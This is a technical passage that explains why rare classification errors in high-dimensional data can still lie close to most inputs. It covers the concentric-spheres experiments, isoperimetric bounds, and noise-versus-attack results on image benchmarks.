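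For the made-up network, μ is −100 and σ is 10.1, so the estimate is 2.6 × 10⁻²³. The exact value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁷, smaller by a factor of more than 10³⁴. A bell curve fitted to u itself, which seems just as reasonable, gives 4 × 10⁻³⁷.

The estimate can also be much too low. Suppose that 499 coefficients are 0.8, well inside the permitted range, and one is 3. An inner point is then misclassified when its coordinate in that direction is above 0.30 or below −0.30. The exact chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹², but the bell-curve estimate is 10⁻⁴⁵.

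| Coefficients | Number wrong | Exact error rate, inner sphere | Bell-curve estimate | Distance from a typical inner point to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 at 1.05, 250 at 0.55 | 500 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 0.46 |
| 499 at 0.8, one at 3 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.27 |

The network with a single wrong coefficient has a much higher error rate than the other, and its errors are closer. The number of wrong coefficients is therefore a poor guide to a network's error rate or to how close its errors are, and the bell curve ranks these two networks in the wrong order.

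Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that they were using the approximation in the tail of the distribution, where its accuracy was unclear. They had checked it only on networks with enough errors to count in a sample of 10 million, where it worked well. That check covers the middle of the curve, but the errors in the table are much farther out. *Quadratic Forms in Gaussian Random Variables Theoretical Results and Applications* (2026) warns that methods that match only a distribution's mean, variance and similar summaries are inaccurate in the tails. It recommends the more refined saddlepoint approximation for probabilities below 10⁻⁸. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction.

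Anyone who has the coefficients could now do better. *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution* (2024) provides software for weighted sums of this kind, and some of its methods stay accurate far into the tails. A guaranteed upper bound is also possible. Gilmer and colleagues tried some inequalities for this purpose and found the results too weak to be interesting, but a bound that uses all the coefficients can be quite tight. Chernoff's inequality says that the error rate on the inner sphere is at most

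∏ [1 − 2t(αᵢ − 1)]^(−1/2)

for any positive t that keeps all the brackets positive. For the network with every coefficient wrong, the best choice is t = 4.44, which gives 0.36¹²⁵, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁶. That is only about 30 times the exact value, and it requires no test points at all.

A network can have a tiny estimated error rate even when it is too small to classify every point correctly. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. Its output can depend on at most 1,000 directions, so at least 1,000 of its coefficients must be zero, and it ignores the corresponding directions. The network gives the same output for every point that lies entirely within those directions, so it must misclassify all such points on one of the two spheres. Their bell-curve estimates of its error rate were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer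 one. The exact exponents are unreliable, but errors should be rare because a random point almost never has nearly all of its length in the ignored directions.

### Training away from a perfect solution

The network trained on a million points might have failed to find a perfect solution. To see whether training would keep such a solution, Gilmer and colleagues started another run with all 500 coefficients inside the permitted range. The starting network gave inner points a probability of 0.0016 of being on the outer sphere and outer points a probability of 0.9994. It made no errors, and its average loss was about 0.001.

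Training made it worse, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The average loss on test data kept falling, while the loss on the worst points the attack could find rose quickly, along with the number of wrong coefficients. A developer watching only the test loss would have had no reason to stop training.

This can happen because the loss is never exactly zero. Even when a network classifies every point correctly, training can still lower the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points. For a random point, the squared coordinates are all small and the network's sum is close to the average of the coefficients. One coefficient can therefore leave the permitted range with almost no effect on the loss of typical points, if the others compensate. The change would be visible only at points with an unusually large share of their length in one or a few directions,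 which almost never occur in a random training sample.

A lower average loss is therefore not evidence that the worst case has improved. The runs also do not show that training always ruins a perfect network, since a network of the same design trained on 50 million fresh points reached a perfect solution without starting from one. With a fixed set of a million points, the coefficients have more freedom to fit accidental features of the sample.

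### Fewer dimensions and failed attacks

The ReLU network's nearby errors seem to depend on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions the spheres are circles, and Gilmer and colleagues could check a dense grid of points. A network trained on only 100 examples appeared to make no errors on either circle.

For dimensions in between, they ran the attack from 100 random starting points, with up to 1,000 steps from each. Below 100 dimensions, every search failed once the network had trained long enough. With 100 dimensions, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7, half the distance between two random points, and with 500 it settled at 0.18. According to the main text, around 60 was the highest dimension at which they could train a network in which the attack found no errors. The exact threshold probably depends on the network, the training and the attack.

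Gilmer and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't mean that no errors exist. By the rule of three, if an attack fails from all 100 randomly chosen starting points, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed from at most about 3% of all starting points. This bound applies only to that attack, with its particular step size and number of steps. Another attack might succeed from most of the same points, and both could miss an error in a small region far from typical points. Only the quadratic network allows a firm conclusion, because its coefficients determine whether it makes any errors, so no search is needed.

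Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, did find adversarial examples for lower-dimensional spheres, again after tests that showed no errors. They kept the radii of 1 and 1.3 but placed 50-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space, because real images also seem to vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, with estimates below 50 for the popular image collections.

Chetan and Kwatra's result doesn't contradict the failed attacks below 100 dimensions, because the two attacks allowed different changes. Chetan and Kwatra allowed any change up to a given size, including changes in the hundreds of directions in which the data never vary. Their errors may therefore be at points that the distribution never generates, as with the tilted boundary between pandas and wombats, so the true error rate could still be zero. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found in 500 dimensions were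 on the spheres themselves.

Chetan and Kwatra couldn't distinguish their classifiers by error counts, so they compared how often each one withstood attacks of increasing size. They had trained one network to predict a point's distance from each sphere instead of which sphere it belonged to. It withstood far more attacks than a standard classifier with the same architecture, and about as many as a network trained on adversarial examples.

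## Why very rare errors can be close to most inputs

In the concentric-spheres experiment, 10 million clean samples from the inner sphere put the ReLU network's error rate there below 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence. Yet searches for nearby errors found them at an average distance of only 0.18. This combination is much less surprising given a theorem that Gilmer and colleagues prove. On a sphere with many dimensions, the set of misclassified points must come close to most points on the sphere unless its probability is extraordinarily small. The theorem holds for every classifier with a non-zero error rate, whatever the shape of that set.

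### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1. All n coordinates have the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The program that draws the points divides each bell-curve value by the length of the vector those values form, which in 500 dimensions is nearly always close to √500, or 22.4. Dividing by a nearly constant number preserves the bell-curve shape, so for large n each coordinate approximately follows N(0, 1/n), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

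Any direction can be called north, and a point's coordinate in that direction is then its height above the equator. In 500 dimensions the heights have a standard deviation of 0.045, so 95% of points have a height between −0.088 and 0.088, which is within about 5 degrees of the equator. On an ordinary globe, the same band contains only 8.8% of the surface. Because north can be any direction, 95% of the points lie in such a band around any equator.

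This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in many high-dimensional spaces to gather close to every large set. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define it through the concentration function, α(ε). Take any set that has at least half of the probability, and add every point within distance ε of it. Then α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can still lie outside. For the sphere, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the bound

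α(ε) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where ε is a distance along the surface. With n = 500 and ε = 0.2, this is about 0.003%. Any set that covers half of the sphere is therefore within 0.2 of at least 99.99% of it.

### The greatest possible distance to an error

A good classifier's error set covers far less than half of the sphere. For small error sets, Gilmer and colleagues' theorem gives approximately

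d(E) ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

Here μ(E) is the error rate on the inner sphere and d(E) the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value exceeds with probability μ. The proof runs as follows:

1. The isoperimetric inequality identifies the shape that spreads least. On a flat surface, a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, which consists of all points above some latitude. If one adds every point within distance r to a set of given probability, a cap grows the least, whatever r is. Gilmer and colleagues take this result from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.
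2. The mean distance to an error set equals the share of points farther than r from it, added up over all values of r by an integral. A cap leaves the largest share outside at every r, so it also has the largest mean distance. It is therefore enough to calculate the distance for a cap.
3. Let the cap contain all points whose height is above h. Heights approximately follow N(0, 1/n), so the cap has probability μ when h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.
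4. A point at a lower height, t, reaches the cap fastest by moving straight north. Near the equator, a short move north raises a point's height by almost the length of the move, so the distance is about h − t. The average of t is 0, which makes the mean distance about h.

Points inside the cap are at distance 0, but step 4 gives them a negative distance. Correcting this hardly matters for small caps. For a cap that covers half of the sphere, the formula gives a mean distance of 0, while the true mean in 500 dimensions is about 0.018.

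The published proof sketch gives the distance in step 4 as √2(h − t), but the curve Gilmer and colleagues plot omits the √2. Geometry supports the curve, because the straight-line distance between two points on the same meridian is their difference in height divided by the cosine of their average latitude. For a point on the equator and a 1% cap in 500 dimensions, the average latitude is 3 degrees, so the correct factor is 1.001. It reaches √2 only at an average latitude of 45 degrees, for example when the point is on the equator and the error is at the pole. Gilmer and colleagues also simulated caps with a million random points, and the results closely matched the curve without √2. The theorem is unaffected, because its formal statement does not specify the constant.

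In 500 dimensions, the bound works out as follows. The third column uses the exact distribution of heights instead of the bell curve.

| Error rate on the sphere | Bound from the formula | Exact mean distance to a cap | Latitude at which the cap begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.104 | 6° |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.233 | 0.231 | 13° |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.414 | 0.406 | 23° |

From the first row to the last, the error rate μ falls by a factor of 10¹⁸, but the distance grows only fourfold. The tail of a bell curve shrinks roughly like e^(−a²/2) at *a* standard deviations from the mean, so the distance grows only like the square root of ln(1/μ). Doubling the distance in the middle row would require an error rate of about 10⁻²⁵. Moving the errors 0.3 away, as far as the outer sphere, would require a rate of about 10⁻¹¹.

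The number of dimensions matters just as much. On a globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a latitude of 78 degrees, so it is far from most of the surface. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share of the sphere extends almost to the equator, and most points lie near the equator. For a fixed error rate, quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the greatest possible distance to the nearest error.

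By the same argument, at least Φ(r√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)) of all points lie within r of the error set, and the share is about equal to this bound when the error set is a cap. For a cap with probability 10⁻⁷ in 500 dimensions, 3% of points are within 0.15 of an error and 93% are within 0.30. The mean distance to the nearest error is therefore close to the median.

Splitting a cap into two opposite caps with the same total probability brings the errors closer to a typical inner point. In the made-up quadratic network with a single wrong coefficient, the errors form two opposite caps with a total probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², and a typical inner point is 0.27 from the nearest error. If the errors formed a single cap with that probability, the distance would be 0.30.

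Gilmer and colleagues also point out that most errors are close to correctly classified points. If a classifier in 500 dimensions misclassifies 1% of the sphere, at least 97% of its errors lie within 0.05 of a point it gets right. They conclude that nobody can recognise an adversarial example by signs of tampering, because ordinary errors on this dataset are also close to correctly classified points.

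### Sixty trained networks

The theorem limits how far away errors can be, but a classifier's errors could be much closer. Gilmer and colleagues therefore measured the distance to errors for 60 trained networks in 500 dimensions. They used three designs: the ReLU network with two hidden layers, the quadratic network, and a larger ReLU network with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights. They trained each design four times on each of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 and an unlimited number of points. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the mean distance to an error from attacks on 100 points.

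All the networks were close to the theoretical curve despite their very different designs. Some were slightly above it, which would be impossible if the measurements were exact. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to noise and to attacks that miss the closest error. Such attacks make distances look too long, so the true distances may be farther below the curve than the measured ones.

The comparison also leaves out networks whose error rate was too low to estimate from a million samples, including the fully trained ReLU network that passed the test of 20 million points. With an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the inner sphere, the theorem would allow a mean distance of up to 0.22, but the attack found errors at 0.18. This network's errors are therefore at least about a fifth closer than the theorem requires, and the gap is wider if its true error rate is lower.

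That gap matters for Gilmer and colleagues' main practical conclusion, that on this dataset only a lower error rate can make a classifier much more robust. That conclusion is correct for a classifier already at the bound. A classifier below the bound could also become more robust if training moved its errors farther away without making them rarer.

### From a proved distance to an error rate

The inequality can be turned round. If someone proves that the mean distance to an error is at least d, the error rate on the sphere is at most about

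μ(E) ≤ 1 − Φ(d√n)

In 500 dimensions, a proved mean distance of 0.4 gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the error rate. Using the exact distribution of heights lowers this limit to 4 × 10⁻²⁰. To reach 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ by the rule of three, a tester would need 1.5 × 10¹⁹ samples with no errors, which would take about 475 years at a billion samples per second.

A proved distance of 0.18 would give a much weaker upper limit, 3 × 10⁻⁵, which 100,000 samples from the inner sphere with no errors would also establish. The test with 10 million samples already gave a limit a hundred times lower. A proof of distance improves on that test only if the distance is more than about 0.22.

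This formula needs a guarantee that errors are at least a certain distance away, so it can't use a distance found by an attack, which is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the nearest errors are 0.18 away on average and a weak attack finds only errors at 0.4. Using 0.4 would give an error rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, when the true distance supports only 3 × 10⁻⁵. For a single input, the guarantee would be a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls such a proof a certificate.

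Nearby errors also don't show that the error rate is high. The made-up quadratic network with all 500 coefficients wrong has errors 0.46 from a typical point on the inner sphere. For that distance, the formula gives an upper limit of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ on the error rate, but the network's exact error rate on that sphere is 10⁻⁵⁷. A cap with the same probability would be 0.67 away. The formula describes only the most favourable shape, a cap, so error sets of other shapes can be rarer and closer than it might suggest.

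### Shared spheres, cubes and strings of bits

The concentric spheres keep the two classes apart. Shafahi and colleagues study tasks in which all classes share one sphere. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and write V for the class's greatest density relative to an even spread. A random point from that class is then misclassified, or has a point with a different predicted label within distance ε along the surface, with probability at least

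1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The region with other labels covers at least half of the sphere, so almost every point lies within a short distance of it. The factor V accounts for classes concentrated in the small part of the sphere that is farther away. If two classes fill opposite halves evenly, V is 2, and in 500 dimensions more than 99.99% of the points are within 0.2 of a point with the other label.

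This result also covers classifiers that make no errors, because its weaker definition of an adversarial example includes correct changes of label. A perfect classifier of the two halves correctly changes its label when a point crosses the equator. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) lists Shafahi and colleagues' work among results that derive adversarial examples from ordinary test errors, but Shafahi and colleagues' theorem does not require the classifier to make any errors.

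Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for images whose pixels range from 0 to 1, which are points in a cube with one dimension per pixel. If U is the greatest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube, the probability is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives π. Suppose a class fills half of the cube evenly, so that U is 2. Then at least 98.6% of its images are misclassified or lie within a straight-line distance of 1 from an image with another label. Spread evenly over an image of 784 pixels, a distance of 1 changes each pixel by about 0.036. Two random points in the cube are typically about 11 apart.

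Another version limits how many pixels an attacker may change, but not the size of each change. With the same class and 784 pixels, at least 99.2% of the images are either already misclassified or can be given a different label by changing at most 70 well-chosen pixels. The cube theorem gives a much weaker result if the attacker may change every pixel, but each only slightly. Shafahi and colleagues call their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how changes are measured.

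In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) derive a similar result for uniformly random strings of n bits, measuring an attack by the number of bits it flips. The number of ones in a random string has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. The error set that grows most slowly is a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within a fixed number of flips of a central string. If the central string is all zeros, a ball with 1% of the probability contains the strings with fewer than about n/2 − 1.16√n ones.

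A typical string has n/2 ones, so an attacker who turns about 1.16√n of them into zeros reaches the ball. For large n, Diochnos and colleagues prove that 1.17√n flips are enough to raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to at least 50%, and 2.34√n flips raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips. Their guarantees for strings of any length require more flips, 1.52√n and 3.04√n. For both bit strings and the sphere, the distance from a typical input to a 1% error set is at most about 1.16/√n of the greatest distance between any two inputs.

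Diochnos and colleagues count a changed string as adversarial only if the classifier gives it the wrong label. They show why this matters using rules that label a string "yes" when certain bits are all 1. In one experiment, the learning algorithm always recovered the exact rule when it involved up to eight of the 100 bits, so the classifier had no errors at any distance. Flipping a few bits could still change the classifier's answer, but the correct answer changed too.

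### Classifiers and data outside the theorem

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem gives no limit when the error rate is exactly zero, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. A classifier with that error rate may make no errors at all, like the quadratic network in the spheres paper that learned all 500 coefficients correctly. That network is a counterexample to the claim, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to the same paper, that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples. But an error set with probability zero can also be close to many points, as with the tilted boundary between pandas and wombats.

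On the concentric spheres, the best possible robustness is known exactly. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) considers the rule that separates the classes at a distance of 1.15 from the centre. This rule makes no errors even if an attacker moves each point by any amount below 0.15, on or off the spheres. The paper also proves that, for any two classes that don't overlap, the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve against moves of up to ε equals the smallest share of the data that must be removed to leave the classes 2ε apart. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so this share is zero for any ε below 0.15. From 0.15 upwards it is one half, because an attacker can then move points from both spheres to the same place between them.

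Nearly perfect classifiers can be robust too, if their errors are rare enough. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* proves this for the method that links points closer than a threshold distance. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, the threshold is 1.489 and the method tolerates moves of up to 0.0375. With N training points on each sphere, it can fail on at most about a fraction N·e^(−cn) of the points, where c is an unspecified positive constant. This agrees with the isoperimetric bound, which allows errors to stay at a fixed distance as n grows if their probability falls exponentially.

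The proof applies in sufficiently high dimensions, and 500 may not be enough. It relies on every inner training point linking to every other one. In 500 dimensions, about 0.7% of pairs of random inner points are more than 1.489 apart, which is too far to link, so many pairs in a large training set would not be linked. The method might still work well in that case, but the proof's argument would no longer apply.

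The distribution of the data can also keep rare errors away from most inputs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny volume. Their proof takes the region that a classifier assigns to a class and removes everything within ε of its edge, which leaves the points an attacker can't move out of the region. In n dimensions, a ball of radius 1 keeps only (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume after this trimming, and other regions inside the ball keep at most about e^(−nε), which is about 10⁻³⁴ for 784 dimensions and ε = 0.1. If the classifier is robust on nearly all of the class, nearly all of the class must lie in the part that remains.

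Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in its own small region and these regions are far enough apart. Concentration alone isn't sufficient, because two classes could gather in the same small volume. In one example, they place the first class in a small cap that extends 0.1 from a point P, and spread the second class evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class is so dense near P that its points are equally likely to be at any distance from P up to 0.1. A classifier that cuts the sphere at the edge of the cap makes no errors. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 succeeds on only a tenth of the first class, and this share is the same in any number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information here, because the density at P is infinite.

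Data can also have many coordinates but vary in only a few ways. Replacing each pixel of 28 by 28 images with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of coordinates and doubles all distances between images. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the smallest change that can fool every classifier also doubles, so the larger images are no easier to attack in principle. The guarantee for Głuch and Urbanke's method of making an accurate classifier more robust likewise depends on the dimension of the surface containing the data rather than on the number of coordinates.

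If the data fill a 50-dimensional sphere inside a 500-dimensional space, n in the theorem is 50. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of that sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be as large as 0.33, instead of 0.10, as long as the attacker stays on the sphere. An attacker who can leave it may find closer errors, as Chetan and Kwatra did with similar data. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that their bounds can still be relevant here, because an attacker can first add a little random noise, which spreads the data over a positive volume. But if that volume is very small, U is still enormous and the bound can still guarantee nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find this problem with real photographs.

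## The same pattern in image and text classifiers

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or sentences, so the exact calculations that worked for spheres can't be done for them. Researchers can still test a classifier on random inputs and then search for errors. If the classifier makes no errors on fresh inputs, the test puts an upper bound on its true error rate. If the test uses noisy copies of one input instead, a result with no errors only limits how often noise of that size causes an error on that input. A test with a few errors gives an estimate of the error rate, but it is often too rough to tell two classifiers apart.

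### A road-sign classifier with no test errors

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks that each choose between two classes of picture. One network tells "road work" signs from "general caution" signs in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of 30-by-30-pixel colour photographs. The network classified every training and test picture correctly. A simple attack then changed its answer on 89.35% of the test pictures.

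The published percentages fit a test of 817 pictures in which the attack succeeded on 730. If the pictures were independent, no errors in 817 would give a 95% upper bound of 0.37% on the true error rate. The real bound may be higher because GTSRB's pictures come from video and include many frames of the same sign.

The attack computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original picture, and tries 256 lengths along that direction, up to 5. The shortest change that worked averaged 0.83 in length. Spread evenly over the picture's 2,700 colour values, a change of that length would alter each value by 0.016, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

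Unlike the search on the concentric spheres, these attacks do not show that the true error rate is above zero, because they could change the colour values in ways that no camera would.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied classifier errors on an artificial visual task in which they controlled how the pictures were made. With practically unlimited training data, the remaining test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between the classes, on pictures that people also find hard. Adversarial attacks, however, found errors almost everywhere, including obvious mistakes. When they restricted the attack to pictures that the task can generate, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, so most adversarial errors on this task did not contribute to the true error rate. Most of the errors that remained were again near the true boundary.

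### Two thousand random changes per picture

Sutton and colleagues also added random noise to each picture on which the attack had worked. They drew 2,000 random changes and scaled them so that none was larger than the smallest successful attack on that picture. None of these changes altered the classifier's label for any of the 730 road-sign pictures.

If adding noise to a picture 2,000 times causes no error, the 95% upper bound on the share of such noise that causes one is 0.15%. The attack had already found an error at that distance for each of the 730 pictures, so the 2,000 trials are no evidence that a picture has none there. When the noise was twice as long, 3 of the 730 pictures changed label at least once. That number rose to 22 at five times the length and 231 at ten times.

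The other experiments gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and more pairs of road signs. They also tested two ready-made networks for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The last three columns of the table give the share of attackable pictures that changed label under at least one of the 2,000 random changes. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

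| Pictures | Test accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise 2 times as long | Noise 5 times as long | Noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

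A picture counts in the last three columns even if only one of the 2,000 changes caused an error, so the error rate under noise is much lower than these figures. The 2,000 longest changes caused 83 errors on one photograph of a cat and 4 on one of an aeroplane.

Most of these classifiers made some ordinary test errors, so their results are about noise rather than a perfect test score. The network that separates coats from sandals classified 99.95% of its test pictures correctly. The attack worked on 30% of them, but noise twice as long as the attack didn't change the network's classification of any of those pictures.

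### Why random noise rarely points in the harmful direction

Random changes to the values in a linear classifier's input mostly cancel out, while changes chosen to cause an error add up. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found such a classifier at least 15 times as robust to uniform random noise as to the worst-case change. The same happens near a picture wherever the boundary is flat, because a random change in n dimensions typically moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by only 1/√n of the change's length. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so random noise has to be about 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary to typically move the picture that far towards or away from it. Half of the time, the noise moves the picture away.

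Sutton and colleagues prove a bound for this case. If the boundary is at distance ε and the noise is spread evenly over a ball of radius δ around the picture, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 picture, the chance that one noisy sample is an error is at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times as long as the distance, and at most 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times as long. Even with the longer noise, 2,000 samples would have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing an error.

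The experiments found far more errors than that. With noise ten times as long as the attack, about 41% of the attackable CIFAR-10 pictures changed label at least once. The most likely reason is that the attack searched along only one line, so the nearest error was often closer than the one it found. If the nearest error is half as far away as the one the attack found, about 0.3% of noise samples cross a flat boundary, or five or six in 2,000. The cat and the aeroplane fit this explanation. If their boundaries were flat, their error rates under noise would put the nearest errors at distances of 0.61 and 0.20, while the attack found errors at 1.94 and 0.39. Curved boundaries could also account for some of the difference.

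The same geometry limits what a tester can conclude when noise causes no errors. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 2,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, so that its error rate under this noise is below 0.15%. Even if the tester could assume a flat boundary, the nearest error might be only a nineteenth as far from the original picture as the noisy copies are. With two million error-free copies, it could still be only a twelfth as far. Making the noise longer helps more than adding samples, but very long noise makes the picture unrecognisable.

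An attacker who can change an input in only a few directions can still do much better than chance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied searches limited to combinations of m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the boundary is nearly flat, the shortest change that causes an error in such a search is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. With 1% of the directions, it is only ten times as long. They tested this on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the measured lengths were on average 4% to 10% above the prediction. The boundaries of these networks must therefore be fairly flat near most pictures.

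### Accurate classifiers with a small margin

Sutton and colleagues also offer a model of how high accuracy, resistance to noise and nearby errors can occur together. In its simplest version, the inputs of each class evenly fill a ball of radius 1, and the two balls almost coincide. The classifier cuts the space with a flat boundary halfway between their centres. In 10,000 dimensions, with the centres 0.1 apart, the model works out as follows:

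- The classifier is wrong on about 3 inputs in 10 million. The balls overlap almost completely, but in so many dimensions nearly all of a ball's points lie close to the flat slice through its centre, and each slice is on the correct side of the boundary.
- All but about 3 inputs in 10 million are within 0.1 of the boundary, so a chosen change of that length is enough to give them the other label.
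- A random change of length 0.5, five times as long, gives the wrong label to only about 4 inputs in a million.

In this model, the gradient points straight at the boundary, so an attack immediately finds the shortest change that crosses it. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for other distributions and for boundaries that are not flat.

Random noise fails to reveal the errors because there is a small distance, called the margin, between a typical input and the boundary. To show this, Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. The classifier then makes no errors on the data, but typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows. Their distance shrinks as fast as the noise's movement in the harmful direction, so noise still changes labels. In any large number of dimensions, a random change of length 0.5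 changes the label of about 15% of inputs. If a classifier withstands random noise, then, typical inputs probably lie some distance from its boundary, but that distance can be very small.

### Estimating the distance from errors under noise

Noise is more informative when it causes enough errors to count. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add an independent bell-curve value with standard deviation σ to every colour value. If the boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the nearest error is at distance

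d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original picture. Noise of that strength typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture by 5.54, about 24 times as far.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with the distances that an attack found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and for most pictures the two were close. One network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, where the network labeled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur.

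For noisy copies of a picture, the relation between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error is a theorem. It holds for every classifier because the noise follows a known distribution, to which an isoperimetric inequality like the one for the sphere applies. If 1% of the noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this limit. This is the closest result to the sphere theorem for real photographs, but it applies to photographs with added noise, not to the originals.

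If errors under noise and errors found by search are so closely related, training on noisy pictures should help against both, but researchers report different results. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks, though less than adversarial training, which trains the network on errors that an attack keeps finding. Sutton and colleagues concluded that it made little difference to resistance and substantially reduced accuracy. With their strongest noise, test accuracy on birds and cats fell from 85% to 76%, while the share of attackable pictures rose slightly, from 90% to 92%.

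The disagreement is partly about what to count. Sutton and colleagues count an attack as successful at any length up to 5, so an error usually still counts after training has moved it farther from the picture. The average length of a successful attack on birds and cats nearly tripled, from 0.37 to 1.05. Some of that increase may come from the lower accuracy, since the average leaves out pictures the network gets wrong without an attack, and those were probably closest to the boundary.

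Training a network on noisy pictures doesn't guarantee that it will classify new noisy pictures correctly. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly. It classified only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise correctly.

### Distances on handwritten digits

On the sphere, a classifier with a 1% error rate must have errors close to most inputs. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether something similar could be true of MNIST's handwritten digits by constructing an error set as far from the digits as they could make it.

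Gilmer and colleagues used a standard method called principal component analysis to find the direction in which the digit pictures vary most. A sphere is equally wide in all directions, but the digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They placed a flat cut across the direction with the most variation, so that 1% of the training pictures lay beyond it, and treated everything beyond the cut as an error. On the test pictures, this half-space had an error rate of 1% and a mean distance of 6.59.

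| Error set | Error rate, μ | Mean distance to the nearest error, d |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Half-space across the direction with most variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Half-space across a direction with little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The half-space with a mean distance of 6.59 rules out a theorem like the sphere's for these digits. Such a theorem would have to hold for every error set with a given error rate, including this one, so at a rate of 1% it could not force the mean distance below 6.59. The ordinary network's errors are about five times closer. The error rate and the shape of the data don't require this, so it must come from the boundary the network learned. No trained classifier has this half-space as its error set, however, so the example doesn't show whether any training method could achieve such a large mean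 distance.

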